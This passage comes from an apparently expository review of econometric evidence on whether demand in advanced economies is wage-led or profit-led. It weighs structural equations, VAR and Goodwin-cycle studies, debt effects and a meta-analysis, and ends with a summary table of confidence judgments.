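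Germany also shows how fragile these results can be. In the 2012 estimates, a one-point rise in the profit share increased German investment by 0.38 percent of GDP, which left a total effect of just −0.03. In the 2015 estimates, the investment effect is no longer significant and is counted as zero, and the total effect is −0.35. The answer changed because of revisions to the official statistics, not because of the financial crisis that began in 2007. Onaran and Obst see a general breakdown of the link between profits and investment after the crisis began, but they report that the German effect also disappears when they end the data in 2007, as the earlier study did.

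Treating statistically insignificant effects as zero adds to the problem. In the later study, the UK's investment effect is modestly positive but narrowly misses the significance threshold, so it is set to zero and British demand appears more strongly wage-led than in the earlier study. The consumption estimates are much steadier. In both studies, every one of these countries has a lower propensity to consume out of profits than out of wages. We can therefore be fairly confident that a lower wage share reduces consumption, but much less confident about how much of that loss investment offsets.

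### What if demand also changes the wage share?

Critics most often object that these equations ignore the effect of demand on the wage share. A boom can raise the wage share by squeezing profits, but it may also lower it for a time because output per worker rises faster than pay. The estimates would then mix the effect of the wage share on demand with the effect of demand on the wage share. Total output raises a similar problem because the equations treat it as a cause of investment, although investment is part of output.

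In *Income Distribution and Aggregate Demand*, a shorter version of their study, Onaran and Galanis (2013) say they could not correct for this because they had no good instrumental variables, meaning outside influences that move the wage share without directly affecting demand. Onaran and Obst assume that any feedback takes longer than a year, which is doubtful because quarterly data from twelve rich countries show signs of feedback.

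Blecker and colleagues tested how much the problem matters for the US between 1963 and 2016. They estimated seven equations, including one for the wage share and one for unit labor costs, first separately, as earlier researchers had done, and then together by the generalized method of moments. This method uses past values of the variables, along with outside influences such as foreign income, to isolate changes that current US demand did not cause. In every comparison, the joint estimates were more wage-led, or less profit-led, than the separate ones. Critics who say the usual method is biased toward wage-led results would have expected the opposite.

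The size and even the sign of the effect depended on why the wage share changed. Blecker and colleagues distinguished changes in firms' monopoly power, which lets them set prices further above cost, from changes in unit labor costs. In one version of their model, a typical fall in monopoly power raises the wage share by 0.9 points. Private demand then rises by 0.8 percent of GDP in the joint estimates and 0.7 percent in the separate ones, so both results are wage-led.

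The results for labor costs are less clear. In the joint estimates for 1963 to 1981, a typical rise in unit labor costs reduced private demand by 1.7 percent of GDP, mainly because exports fell. For 1982 to 2016, the joint estimate is a rise of 0.6 percent and the separate estimate is a fall of 0.8 percent, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The study therefore answers the criticism that the usual method exaggerates wage-led demand, but it does not show that higher labor costs have increased US demand in recent decades.

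This gives some numerical support to Skott's argument that the cause of a change in the wage share matters. When the wage share falls because labor costs fall, exports rise somewhat. If it falls because firms widen their margins, their prices stay the same or rise, so there are no extra exports and demand is more likely to fall.

The study also offers an explanation for the failure to find an effect of profits on US investment. Most researchers combine business investment and house building, although housing made up about a quarter of US private fixed investment between 1960 and 2018. Higher profits may encourage firms to buy equipment while lower wages discourage households from buying homes. Blecker and colleagues' estimates have these opposite signs, so the two effects could cancel out in total investment. However, the evidence for the effect on business investment is weak because its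 response to the wage share is usually not statistically significant.

Blecker and colleagues' exact figures deserve little weight because they estimated more than 40 coefficients from only 54 yearly observations. One version of their model implies that a typical rise in labor costs since 1982 would increase the wage share by about 8.6 points, although the actual wage share varied by only about 5 points over the period. The researchers point this out and ask readers to rely on the direction of the results. The results also do not settle the dispute with economists who relate total output directly to the wage share, such as Nelson Barbosa-Filho and Lance Taylor, who found the US to be profit-led.

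### Debt, house prices and inequality among households

The basic consumption equation includes only wages and profits. But between 1980 and 2007, household debt, house prices and the share of income going to the richest households all rose sharply in many rich countries, and leaving these out could distort the estimates. If families borrowed to keep spending while the wage share fell, an equation without debt would understate how much the lower wage share held back consumption.

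Stockhammer and Wildauer (2016), in *Debt-driven growth?*, added these influences to the equations and estimated them for 18 OECD countries from 1980 to 2013. They separated households' existing debt from their new borrowing, since new borrowing pays for current spending while existing debt requires interest payments. They included house prices because a more valuable home makes its owner richer and can secure a larger loan.

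Greater inequality among households may reduce consumption, because rich households save a larger share of their income. But it may also raise consumption if people spend more to keep up with richer neighbors, who spend more to keep up with those above them. Economists call this an expenditure cascade.

With all of this included, demand is still wage-led on average across the 18 countries. Stockhammer and Wildauer find no effect of inequality among households, which may mean that the two influences offset each other or that neither is strong. They find strong effects of debt and property prices, which were the main drivers of demand in the decade before the 2007 crisis. Changes in the wage share therefore explain only a small part of the booms and slumps of that period. The findings also fit the argument that borrowing kept wage-led economies growing while their wage shares fell.

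By pooling 18 countries, Stockhammer and Wildauer could use a much wider range of experience than any single country offers, but they had to assume that households and firms respond in the same way in every country. They defend this assumption as a reasonable approximation and argue that the countries differed mainly in what happened to debt and house prices. Even so, an average for 18 countries cannot show that any particular one is wage-led, and the table above suggests that responses do differ, at least in trade.

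The wage share also conceals inequality among employees, because national accounts count the salaries and bonuses of top executives as wages. Executive pay rose steeply in the US and the UK. Onaran and Galanis note that the wage share would have fallen further without it, but most countries lack the data to exclude it. If highly paid managers save like shareholders, the estimates understate how much ordinary workers spend out of an extra dollar. A shift of income from office staff to a few very well-paid engineers could then reduce consumption without changing the measured wage share.

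### How far the data reach

Onaran and Galanis ended their data in 2007 because two crisis years would have been too few to test whether the economy had begun to behave differently. Later studies partly fill this gap. Onaran and Obst report that their overall results change little when they include the years after 2007, although some investment equations do change. The studies by Stockhammer and Wildauer and by Blecker and colleagues also cover the crisis and the start of the recovery, and both find that demand is wage-led, at least on average or for some causes of a change in the wage share.

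None of these studies uses data from after 2016, and they describe slow changes. In Blecker and colleagues' series, the US wage share moved within a range of about 5 points over more than half a century. Economists estimated these equations from data that include no fall of that size within two or three years.

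## Estimates in which demand and the wage share affect each other

Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. A recession cuts output to 96, but firms keep most of their staff because they expect to need them again, so wages fall only to 59. The wage share rises from 60 to about 61.5 percent. The recession caused that rise, but an economist who looked only at output and the wage share might conclude that the higher wage share had weakened demand, and therefore that demand is profit-led.

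A simple regression can also be biased in the opposite direction, toward finding that demand is wage-led. Late in a long boom, a tight labor market squeezes profits, so the wage share rises while output is high. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how quickly wages and productivity respond to the business cycle.

Most structural studies assume that demand has little effect on the wage share. Aggregative studies relate total output or utilization directly to the wage share, and most add a second equation for the effect of demand on the wage share. They usually find that demand is profit-led, even in the US, where the structural evidence for wage-led demand is strongest.

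### The Goodwin cycle

Most of this work starts from Goodwin's 1967 model, in which workers spend all their wages and owners invest all their profits. Barrales-Ruiz, Mendieta-Muñoz and colleagues (2021), in *The distributive cycle*, reduce it to two equations:

growth of the employment rate = k × profit share − (q + n)

growth of the wage share = r × employment rate − (c + q)

Here k is output per unit of capital, q is productivity growth and n is growth of the labor force. The number r measures how strongly a tight labor market pushes up real wages, and c is a constant. In the first equation, profits pay for new capital, and the employment rate rises if capital grows faster than productivity and the labor force combined. In the second, the wage share rises when real wages grow faster than productivity. This is the profit squeeze, in which a boom raises the wage share and so lowers the profit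 share.

At the start of a recovery, unemployment is high and the wage share is low, so profits are large and firms expand and hire. After some years, workers are scarce enough to win raises above productivity growth, and the wage share climbs. Investment slows, and employment begins to fall while the wage share is still high. In the slump that follows, unemployment slows wage growth until it falls below productivity growth. Profits then recover, and firms expand again.

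These phases trace a counterclockwise loop on a graph with economic activity on the horizontal axis and the wage share on the vertical axis. US data since the Second World War show such loops, though less clearly after 2000. Economists on both sides accept that the loops exist and largely accept the profit squeeze, but they disagree about what ends the boom. In Goodwin's own model, the boom ends because there is too little profit to invest, and demand plays no part. Newer versions use capacity utilization instead of employment and let demand determine output. In these versions, the boom ends because the wage share has risen and demand is profit-led. But a boom could also end for reasons unrelated to the wage share, and the graph would look much the same.

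### Separating the two effects

The standard tool is a vector autoregression, or VAR. In its simplest form it has two equations:

wage share = constant + effects of past wage shares and past utilization + surprise

utilization = constant + effects of past wage shares and past utilization + surprise

Using past values solves part of the problem, since this quarter's output cannot have caused last year's wage share. But unexpected changes in output and the wage share often occur in the same quarter. In the recession described above, output is unexpectedly low while the wage share is unexpectedly high, and the VAR alone does not identify which caused the other.

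Each of two underlying shocks may affect each of two variables immediately, which makes four unknown effects. The data provide only three relevant numbers, the variance of each surprise and the covariance between them, so the researcher has to fix one effect in advance, usually by setting it to zero. The common choice, which Barrales-Ruiz and colleagues call the standard ordering, lets the wage share affect output within the quarter but lets output affect the wage share only later. This ordering attributes the whole same-quarter correlation to the wage share, so in the recession example it would treat high wages as the cause of the fall in output.

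### From the United States to 81 countries

The most influential estimate, in Barbosa-Filho and Taylor's *Distributive and Demand Cycles in the US Economy* (2006), uses quarterly data on output and the labor share in the US business sector from 1948 to 2002. Kiefer and Rada (2015) extended the approach to quarterly data for thirteen OECD countries from the 1970s to 2012. *A global race to the bottom* (Vechsuruck 2024) summarizes both sets of results and adds annual estimates for 81 countries between 1950 and 2019, though many of the national series begin only in the 1990s.

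| Sample | Effect on utilization of a 1 percent higher wage share | Effect on the wage share of 1 percent higher utilization |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.31% | +1.92% |
| Thirteen OECD countries | −0.06% | +5.39% |
| 34 advanced economies | −0.08% | +3.54% |
| 47 developing economies | −0.07% | +2.64% |

Every row combines profit-led demand with a profit squeeze. The effects in the last column look implausibly large because they measure how far the wage share would eventually move if utilization stayed 1 percent higher indefinitely, and no boom lasts that long.

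The profit-led effects are small outside the US. If the wage share falls from 60 to 59 percent, utilization rises by about 0.5 percent in the US estimate but by only about 0.1 percent in the two groups of rich countries. The structural estimate for the US was a loss of about 0.4 percent of GDP before the multiplier, so the two methods contradict each other there. For the typical rich country the results are closer, even when one method finds demand wage-led and the other finds it profit-led, because many of the structural estimates were also near zero.

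Utilization has to be measured against a trend, which Vechsuruck calculated in five ways. Demand came out profit-led each time, but the effect for all 81 countries together ranged from 0.01 to 0.07 percent. The table uses the results from the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a common method of smoothing a series, which gave the largest effect.

Estimating both equations together does not fully remove the problem of two-way causation, although Vechsuruck argues that it does. The equations contain only the previous year's values, so they establish only that a high wage share tends to come before weak demand. This would happen even if the wage share did not cause the downturn, because the profit squeeze makes the wage share high at the end of a boom, just before demand weakens.

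The US result also conflicts with both the theory and the structural estimates, in which a higher wage share raises consumption. When Barbosa-Filho and Taylor divided their total effect among the components of demand, a higher wage share reduced consumption by more than it reduced investment and net exports combined, as *Goodwin or Kalecki in Demand?* points out.

### Lags and productivity

In *Goodwin or Kalecki in Demand?*, Engelbert Stockhammer and Robert Stehrer tried to reproduce the US estimate and found severe autocorrelation. When the equation predicted too much output in one quarter, it tended to do so again in the next, so it had left out something systematic. Autocorrelation biases the results of an equation that includes past values, as this one did. Demand was profit-led, as Barbosa-Filho and Taylor had found, when the equation included two quarters of past values, but wage-led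 when it included four.

Barrales-Ruiz and colleagues, who defend the Goodwin cycle, agree that the 2006 estimates cannot support a causal conclusion because they omit same-quarter effects. Their own VAR covers the US from 1949 to early 2020 and uses eleven or fifteen quarters of past values, enough to remove the autocorrelation. With the standard ordering, an unexpected rise in the labor share reduces output for about four quarters and employment for about six, which answers the criticism about lags. But when they reverse the ordering, so that output can affect the labor share immediately, the effect on output is no longer significant and the effect on employment is only marginally so, although the profit squeeze appears under both orderings.

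The case for profit-led demand in these models thus depends heavily on the assumption that output cannot change the wage share within a quarter. Barrales-Ruiz and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that real wages adjust slowly. That is true, but the wage share is the hourly wage divided by output per hour, and output per hour can change at once. A factory that sells 5 percent more rarely needs 5 percent more managers or maintenance staff, so its output per hour rises. Several studies that Barrales-Ruiz and colleagues review find that an upswing lowers the labor share at first and raises it only later, but the standard ordering sets that first effect to zero.

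*The Neo-Goodwinian Model Reconsidered* (Cauvel 2019) tested how much this matters, using US data from 1947 to 2016. Under the standard ordering, an unexpected rise of about one percentage point in the growth of the wage share reduced utilization by a cumulative 1.4 percent over ten quarters. Cauvel then replaced the wage share with its two parts, the real wage and productivity. Productivity had a large effect on output when it could affect output immediately but not the reverse, but that effect shrank by more than two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant when output could affect productivity immediately. Most of the apparent harm from a high wage share came from quarters in which output and productivity fell together.

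In a final test, Cauvel removed the cyclical part of productivity from the wage share. A rise of about one point in the growth of this adjusted wage share increased utilization by 0.7 percent, so demand was wage-led. The effect was significant in only one quarter, although with the Hodrick-Prescott filter it was about twice as large and lasted six quarters. These results also change with the ordering of the variables. They are good evidence that the usual profit-led estimate depends on how a researcher treats productivity, but weaker evidence that US demand is wage-led within a year or two.

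Defenders of the Goodwin cycle have replied to Cauvel. Barrales-Ruiz and colleagues object that the models in which Cauvel enters wages and productivity separately fail standard specification tests. Von Arnim and Eick (2025), in *Pseudo, or not?*, cite a theoretical result that productivity moving with the cycle cannot by itself generate the counterclockwise loops. That result does not answer Cauvel's main point, because productivity can distort an estimate of the effect of wages on demand even if it could never produce the whole cycle.

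A study by Ivan Mendieta-Muñoz and coauthors, summarized by Barrales-Ruiz and colleagues, offers a better reply. It separates wages from productivity and lets output affect productivity immediately, as Cauvel recommends. It still finds that higher real wages reduced US output between 1948 and 1985, but they had no significant effect after that. *Changing dynamics and tail risks of aggregate demand and income distribution* (Barrales-Ruiz and Mendieta-Muñoz, 2024) likewise finds that the profit-led effect became much weaker in recent decades. The evidence for profit-led demand in the US is therefore strongest for the period before 1985.

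Even estimates that keep the original approach may be less precise than they appear. Wheaton (2025), in *Are VAR models evidence for a profit-led Goodwin pattern?*, replicated the US estimates, extended them to recent years and found that the profit-led effect was not statistically significant. The figure of −0.31 in the table is the ratio of two estimates, the effect of the wage share and the speed at which utilization returns to normal. Both are uncertain, so their ratio can have a very wide margin of error, which Wheaton calculated using the delta method and Fieller's theorem. The insignificant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but it does not show that demand is wage-led.

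### Debt as a common cause

Household or company debt could produce the same loops without profit-led demand. A boom raises the wage share by tightening the labor market, and it also encourages borrowing. Eventually borrowers have to cut their spending to service their debts, and the economy turns down. The wage share is high at that point but did not cause the downturn. Stockhammer and Jo Michell, who built a theoretical model of this kind with company debt, call the result a pseudo-Goodwin cycle. In their simulations the loops appeared even when demand was weakly wage-led.

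Von Arnim and Eick found the same in models that use stock market valuations instead of debt, even though they favor the Goodwin explanation. Barrales-Ruiz and colleagues had earlier added stock market valuations to their US estimates and found that demand remained profit-led under the standard ordering, but share prices are a poor measure of household debt.

Cauvel and Kim (2026), in *Goodwin and Household Credit-Driven Cycles*, included household debt in a model of annual US data for 1952 to 2019. They found no significant effect of the labor share on GDP, even with the standard ordering, which favors a profit-led result. The profit squeeze remained. The finding of no significant effect holds only if the model includes fiscal and monetary policy; without them, a short-lived profit-led effect returns. When they let GDP affect the labor share within the same year, demand became significantly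 wage-led.

They also studied 30 economies, most of them rich. A rise in household debt led to a brief increase in output and then a decline lasting several years, while changes in the wage share had no significant effect. The wage share estimates are imprecise, so they don't rule out effects as small as those in Vechsuruck's panel. The results still suggest that debt matters more than the wage share for the timing of booms and slumps, which agrees with what Stockhammer and Wildauer found using structural equations.

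### Three decisions by US presidents

All these studies try to infer cause and effect from ordinary business-cycle movements. A more direct test would use events outside the cycle that changed workers' bargaining position. González (2025), in *Bargaining Shocks and the Macroeconomy*, looks for such events in US presidents' attitudes toward labor disputes.

González treats two presidential decisions as increases in workers' bargaining power and a third as a decrease. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a national strike after the companies refused the union's demands. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful in June, and the workers then struck for 53 days and won the terms their union had originally proposed. In January 1962, President Kennedy gave two million federal employees the right to bargain collectively, and 22 states passed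 similar laws for their own employees during the decade. In August 1981, President Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers and banned them from federal employment for life. Their union lost its legal recognition two months later. Each decision had little direct effect on national wages but signaled to other employers and unions how the government would act.

The method begins with a VAR for the labor share, output and unemployment from 1949 to 2019. Many sets of causal effects fit such data equally well. González keeps only those in which a rise in bargaining power increases the labor share at first, and doesn't restrict how the rise affects output and unemployment. With this restriction alone, the effect on output could be positive or negative. González then requires bargaining power to have risen in the second quarters of 1952 and 1962 and fallen in the third quarter of 1981.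 About 83 percent of the sets that passed the first test fail this one.

In those that also show demand rising at the start of three military buildups, a typical increase in bargaining power reduces output by about 0.5 percent immediately and by 0.8 percent or slightly more after ten years. Without this requirement, the long-run loss is about 0.5 percent. Unemployment rises for a few years and then returns to where it started. The labor share rises at first, as the method requires, but ends up about 0.1 percentage point lower. González suggests that higher unemployment weakens workers' position again and cancels the initial gain.

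Truman wanted steel for the war and Reagan wanted the controllers back at work, so neither acted in order to raise or lower demand. If output changes after such a decision, it is harder to argue that output caused the change in bargaining power, or that debt caused both. A correlation over the business cycle does not weaken either explanation, however many countries and years it covers, because the same feedback is present in every one.

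The result is still less secure than the idea behind it. It rests on only three episodes, and the 1952 strike stopped steel production for weeks, which would have cut output whatever happened to the wage share. More seriously, González assumes that a fall in demand immediately lowers the wage share. When the wage share rises as output falls, as in the opening example, the model cannot attribute both changes to weak demand alone, so it has to add either worse technology or greater bargaining power for workers as a cause. It attributes about 60 percent of the output lost in the recession that began in 1973 to bargaining power, although the price of oil roughly quadrupled that winter. The model may therefore treat some ordinary recessions as evidence that workers' bargaining power reduces output.

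The findings make it harder to claim that strengthening unions would have raised US output. They are weaker evidence on whether demand is wage-led, because the wage share did not stay higher. After ten years, output was still depressed but the wage share was slightly below its starting point, so a high wage share cannot explain the lasting part of the loss.

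## Short-run and long-run effects, and what the literature shows as a whole

A change in the wage share may affect demand differently after six months than after ten years, which could explain part of the disagreement between structural and aggregative studies. In *Wage-led versus profit-led demand regimes* (2016), Blecker argued that demand is more likely to be profit-led, or at least less strongly wage-led, in the short run and more likely to be wage-led in the long run. VAR studies, which mostly find profit-led demand, usually follow a shock for a few quarters or years, while structural equations capture a mixture of early and late effects.

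When wages fall behind productivity across an economy, exporters can lower prices on their next orders, and firms that were short of cash can spend their extra profits on equipment within the year. Households react more slowly if they think the squeeze on their pay is temporary, because they can save less and keep spending as before. They move to a cheaper home or give up a second car only once they accept that the lower income is permanent. By then some of the early gains may be gone, because foreign rivals may have cut their own costs. Firms that have already bought the equipment justified by their higher margins also need more customers before they buy more.

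Bhaduri and Marglin expected nearly the opposite order, with consumption adjusting first and orders for long-lived equipment last. Theory can't settle the order, because higher profits may affect investment quickly through cash and slowly through plans for new plants, while households with no savings or credit have to cut back at once. In *Wage-led versus profit-led demand*, Stockhammer (2015) suspects that many studies reach distorted results because they leave out debt and other financial influences, which may also help explain why the studies conflict.

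### Europe since 1998

Lima and Marques (2026), in *Estimating a simultaneous-equations spatial panel model of demand and distribution*, looked for a reversal over time in annual data for the 27 members of the European Union from 1998 to 2024. They estimated an equation for demand together with one for the wage share, and let each country respond to its neighbors, with nearer countries counting for more. Their demand equation is

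utilization = constant + 0.36 × last year's utilization − 0.133 × wage share − 0.334 × neighbors' wage share + other influences

If the wage share is one percentage point higher, utilization is 0.13 points lower in the same year. About 36% of each year's loss carries over into the next, so a permanent one-point rise eventually lowers utilization by 0.133/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.21 points. A permanent one-point rise in neighbors' wage shares eventually lowers it by 0.52 points.

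Lima and Marques then used local projections, which fit a separate regression for each year after a change in the wage share. Utilization responds to a one-unit rise as follows:

| Years after the rise | Country's own wage share | Neighbors' wage shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.91 | −1.23 |
| 1 | −3.73 | −1.85 |
| 2 | −0.21 | +1.60 |
| 3 | +0.74 | +3.10 |
| 4 | +0.41 | +3.29 |

They conclude that European demand is profit-led at first and wage-led later. But the long-run effects from their equations are still negative, so their two methods disagree. This is partly because the equations get the long-run effect by dividing the first year's effect by 1 − 0.36, which enlarges it but cannot change its sign. An economy that was profit-led in the first year would therefore look profit-led in the long run even if it had become wage-led.

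Local projections can detect a switch, but the detailed results here are hard to believe. The first-year effect of a country's own wage share is more than twenty times as large as in the equations. The gains in the third and fourth years offset only about a sixth of the earlier losses. Since nothing holds the wage share at its new level, it may have fallen back by then.

A more serious problem affects both methods. Lima and Marques try to isolate changes in the wage share that demand did not cause, but their instrumental variables include the current year's output growth. Utilization is output relative to its trend, so output growth is not independent of it. Using output growth as an instrument can make the usual rise in the wage share during a recession look like the recession's cause.

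The result for neighboring countries adds to the suspicion. Higher wages there should help a country's exporters, as they do in Onaran and Galanis's model, but here they are associated with weaker demand at home in the same year. A recession that hit all of Europe at once would produce this pattern. The equations control separately for the financial crisis and the pandemic, but not for the euro area's recession of 2011 to 2013.

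The −0.133 figure is therefore weak evidence that European demand is profit-led in the short run, and the later reversal is only a hint. Simulations of Germany by Gustav Horn and Andrew Watt, which Lima and Marques cite, bear more directly on Blecker's mechanism. Using quarterly data for 2001 to 2015, Horn and Watt found that a 1 percent rise in wages substantially reduced net exports and increased consumption over time.

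### Slow and fast movements in twenty countries

*Can Growth Be Both Wage-Led and Profit-Led* (Dominy, 2024) compares the wage share with the growth of GDP per person in 20 countries. The data begin in 1875 for Sweden and in the early twentieth century for many others, and end in 2018 at the latest. The paper uses wavelet analysis, which splits each series into slow and fast waves.

In waves shorter than 12 years, the wage share and growth move in opposite directions in almost every country, though the correlations are mostly small. In waves longer than 32 years, they move together in 14 of the 20 countries. This looks like Blecker's pattern, but with a very long long run, since the correlation is still negative in most countries in waves of 12 to 32 years.

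To tell cause from effect, Dominy looks at which series turns first. A rise in the wage share followed by a rise in growth fits wage-led demand, while the reverse order fits a profit squeeze. Most countries' slow waves fit the wage-led reading better, but for the US since 1970 Dominy cannot choose between the two. A century holds only about three waves of this length, so each correlation rests on very few independent observations. The order is also ambiguous in a repeating wave, because a series that peaks ten years before another also peaks some decades after the other's previous peak. Dominy does not claim to prove causation and notes that a third variable could drive both series.

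Among the exceptions, the wage share and growth move in opposite directions over the long run in the Netherlands, New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and Belgium, all small exporting countries, while Britain's correlation is close to zero. Austria, Belgium and Ireland are also among the four countries that Onaran and Obst found profit-led using entirely different methods. This overlap makes it more credible that small open economies differ from large ones, although the Belgian and Irish correlations are no longer significantly negative when Dominy measures income after depreciation.

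### Long-run growth in the United States

Some of the economists who defend the Goodwin cycle also think that the long run is wage-led. Barrales-Ruiz, Mendieta-Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *Growth is wage-led in the long run*, used quarterly US data from 1948 to 2023 and a vector error correction model. A model of this type assumes that several variables wander from quarter to quarter but tend to return to a stable relationship with one another. Here that relationship is

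GDP growth = B × labor share + C × unemployment rate

and B and C may change gradually over the decades. The estimates of B mostly lie between 0.25 and 0.40, so a labor share one point lower goes with growth that is 0.25 to 0.40 percentage points slower.

This effect is far larger than the structural studies found. In those studies, a lower wage share reduces the level of GDP once. If growth is 0.25 points a year slower for ten years, GDP ends up about 2.5 percent lower, roughly six times the loss that Onaran and Galanis estimated for the US before the multiplier.

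The evidence for such a large effect is weak. Growth and the labor share both declined over the period, and a straight line through their averages for seven successive periods of about eleven years already has a slope of 0.24. Anything else that slowed growth in those decades, such as slower workforce growth, could produce a similar line, and the model controls only for unemployment. Barrales-Ruiz and colleagues call an effect significant when a 68 percent credible interval excludes zero, a much looser standard than the usual 95 percent. Even by that standard, the effect is not significant between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s.

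Barrales-Ruiz and colleagues also tried to find out why growth might be wage-led. Blecker's explanation is that consumption grows more slowly when wages lag. The alternative is induced technical change, in which expensive labor gives firms more reason to find ways of using less of it, so productivity grows faster. When Barrales-Ruiz and colleagues replaced GDP growth with consumption growth, they found an effect of similar size. With productivity growth, the effect was smaller and became significant only after about 2000. They warn that the comparison favors consumption, because consumption is part of GDP and the two series move closely together.

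The consumption explanation supports the second premise of the argument about AI, because it implies that a low wage share leaves firms short of buyers. In the productivity explanation, a low wage share slows growth by weakening firms' incentive to save labor, which limits supply. That explanation would fit poorly with an economy in which the wage share was falling because firms were replacing labor so fast.

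### A regime that changes over time

Carrillo-Maldonado and Nikiforos (2024), in *Estimating a Time-Varying Distribution-Led Regime*, argue that whether an economy is wage-led or profit-led must depend on the wage share itself. Otherwise, demand would be highest at zero wages in a profit-led economy and at zero profits in a wage-led one, and they reject both results as absurd. In their view, an economy becomes less profit-led as the profit share rises. One possible reason, which they take from Thomas Palley, is that firms invest less of each additional dollar of profit when profits are already high.

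They tested this with a VAR whose coefficients can drift from quarter to quarter, fitted to US data from 1947 to 2019. With the standard ordering, in which output cannot affect the wage share within the quarter, the US became more profit-led until the 1970s and less so afterwards. In roughly the last fifteen years of the data, the wage share had no significant effect on growth. Adding household debt, or the trade and government balances, did not change these results.

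Reversing the ordering did change the result. Demand then came out wage-led in the mid-1970s, when it is most profit-led under the standard ordering, and again from the mid-1980s onward. These results are not significant for most of the period, but they are for the last fifteen years. Neither ordering shows profit-led demand in the recent US economy, since the standard one shows no effect and the reversed one shows wage-led demand. Cauvel and Kim's model with household debt produced the same two results.

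The study by Carrillo-Maldonado and Nikiforos only partly supports Blecker's hypothesis. Until the late 1990s, a higher wage share reduced growth more at longer horizons, up to three years, which is the opposite of what Blecker predicts. Since then, the estimates have become more favorable to wages at longer horizons, but they are not statistically different from zero in this period.

Other economists disagree about the direction of change. Laura Carvalho and Armon Rezai found that the US became more profit-led after 1981. They attributed this to rising inequality, because a higher wage share adds less to consumption when much of it goes to well-paid people. Both this effect and the one Carrillo-Maldonado and Nikiforos describe could be real, working in opposite directions.

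### Averaging 578 estimates

Dammerer and colleagues found 60 studies with original estimates available by October 2019 and could use 33 of them. These 33 contain 578 estimates for 59 countries and regions. Each estimate measures the effect on demand of a one-point rise in the wage share, so a positive number means demand is wage-led.

| | Total demand | Domestic demand |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 218 | 360 |
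| Mean effect | −0.14 | +0.27 |
| Standard deviation | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Estimates that are wage-led | 47% | 71% |
| Mean after correcting for publication bias | −0.025 to −0.037 | +0.29 to +0.32 |

The individual estimates are so widely scattered that both standard deviations are much larger than the means. Some are far outside any plausible range. Dammerer and colleagues discarded one for Italy that put the effect at 296, which would mean a one-point rise in the wage share nearly quadruples demand.

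The means in the two columns come from different sets of studies and countries, so the gap of 0.41 between them is a misleading estimate of the average effect of trade. The gap is larger than the trade effect in any of the nine advanced economies that Onaran and Galanis studied.

The 33 studies are also not a random sample. Dammerer and colleagues had to leave out many VAR studies, which tend to find profit-led demand, because those studies don't report the required number. Counting estimates also gives more influence to papers that report many of them. Earlier reviews that counted studies rather than estimates found a wage-led majority for both total and domestic demand.

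#### Publication bias

Journals may prefer significant or surprising results, and researchers may then leave other results in a drawer. To detect this, Dammerer and colleagues use the fact that small samples give more scattered estimates. If researchers published everything, the scatter would be even on both sides of the true value. If they hold some results back, the imprecise estimates that remain will lean to one side. The test fits the line

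estimate = b0 + b1 × imprecision

in which b1 measures the lean and b0 is what a perfectly precise study would find. Imprecision normally means the standard error, but only 9 percent of the estimates come with one. Dammerer and colleagues therefore use one divided by the square root of the number of observations.

For total demand, the fitted line has a slope (b1) of −0.675 and an intercept (b0) of −0.025. It predicts an effect of −0.13 for a study with 40 observations, −0.08 for one with 160, and almost zero for a very large one. A version that uses one divided by the number of observations gives −0.037, which is tiny but statistically significant. The more negative effects predicted for smaller studies suggest that profit-led results were more likely to be published. For domestic demand there is no sign of this pattern.

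The corrected figures are less reliable than the uncorrected ones. Sample size is a crude measure of precision and explains less than 2 percent of the variation in the total-demand estimates. The calculation also weights estimates by sample size, which gives two large multi-country studies a lot of influence. Dammerer and colleagues themselves describe the evidence of bias as mixed.

#### What moves the estimates

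They then examined which features of a study go with higher or lower estimates of the effect on total demand. With all features included at once, estimates for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are 0.36 more wage-led than those for other countries. This matters a good deal for advanced economies, because about a quarter of the estimates are for countries outside the OECD. If that were the only difference between the two groups, the mean of −0.14 would split into roughly −0.04 for the OECD and −0.40 for the rest.

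Estimates are more wage-led by 0.44 when studies control for the exchange rate in the export equation, and by 0.34 when they control for interest rates in the investment equation. They are also more wage-led by about the same amount when studies control for debt and credit, as Stockhammer's argument would suggest, though that result is only marginally significant. Estimates published in peer-reviewed journals are more profit-led by 0.21.

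Surprisingly, the choice between structural and aggregative methods makes no significant difference to the results once Dammerer and colleagues control for other features of the studies. Studies whose methods can handle two-way causation have somewhat more wage-led results in the simpler comparisons, but not in the full one. This classification is generous because it includes error-correction models, which do not by themselves separate cause from effect. Including the omitted VAR studies might also have changed the comparison.

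Together, these features explain about half of the variation in the estimates for total demand but only 4 percent for domestic demand. Dammerer and colleagues also calculated what a study with the best available features would find. For total demand, the result lies between −0.19 and +0.74, a range that includes zero but lies mostly on the wage-led side. For domestic demand, it lies between 0.24 and 0.63.

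Country characteristics probably also affect whether an economy is wage-led or profit-led. Oyvat, Elgin and Oztunalı (2018), in *Wage-led vs. profit-led growth*, estimated the effect separately for 41 countries and then looked for traits that predict the regime. According to Dammerer and colleagues' summary, countries with higher government spending tend to be more wage-led, and those with more private credit tend to be more profit-led. These patterns need confirmation, because the estimate of 296 for Italy comes from the same work.

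#### What the averages leave out

Dammerer and colleagues excluded estimates that include a multiplier. This makes the studies comparable but means the averages understate the final effect on output. They also excluded simulations in which wage shares change in several countries at once, so the mean of −0.14 describes a country that changes its wage share while its trading partners do not. The average for domestic demand is a better guide to the effect of wage shares falling in many countries at once.

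Averaging the estimates also cannot remove an error that most studies share. If Cauvel is right about productivity, most VARs are biased towards finding demand profit-led. Estimates for domestic demand agree more closely partly because nearly all of them come from economists in the Kaleckian tradition, who use similar methods.

### How wage-led are the advanced economies?

Whether advanced economies are wage-led depends on whose demand is measured, how many countries' wage shares change together, and the time horizon. The judgments below weigh the structural, aggregative and long-run evidence together.

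| Case | Most likely answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic demand in most advanced economies | Wage-led | Fairly high |
| Total demand in the US in recent decades | Neutral to wage-led | Moderate |
| Total demand in the euro area, Japan or the UK, each acting alone | Close to neutral | Moderate |
| Total demand in a small open economy acting alone | Varies, often profit-led | Moderate |
| Total demand when wage shares fall in many countries together | Wage-led | Moderate |
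| Total demand in the first year or two | Unclear, possibly profit-led | Low |
| Growth over several decades | Wage-led in most large countries | Low |

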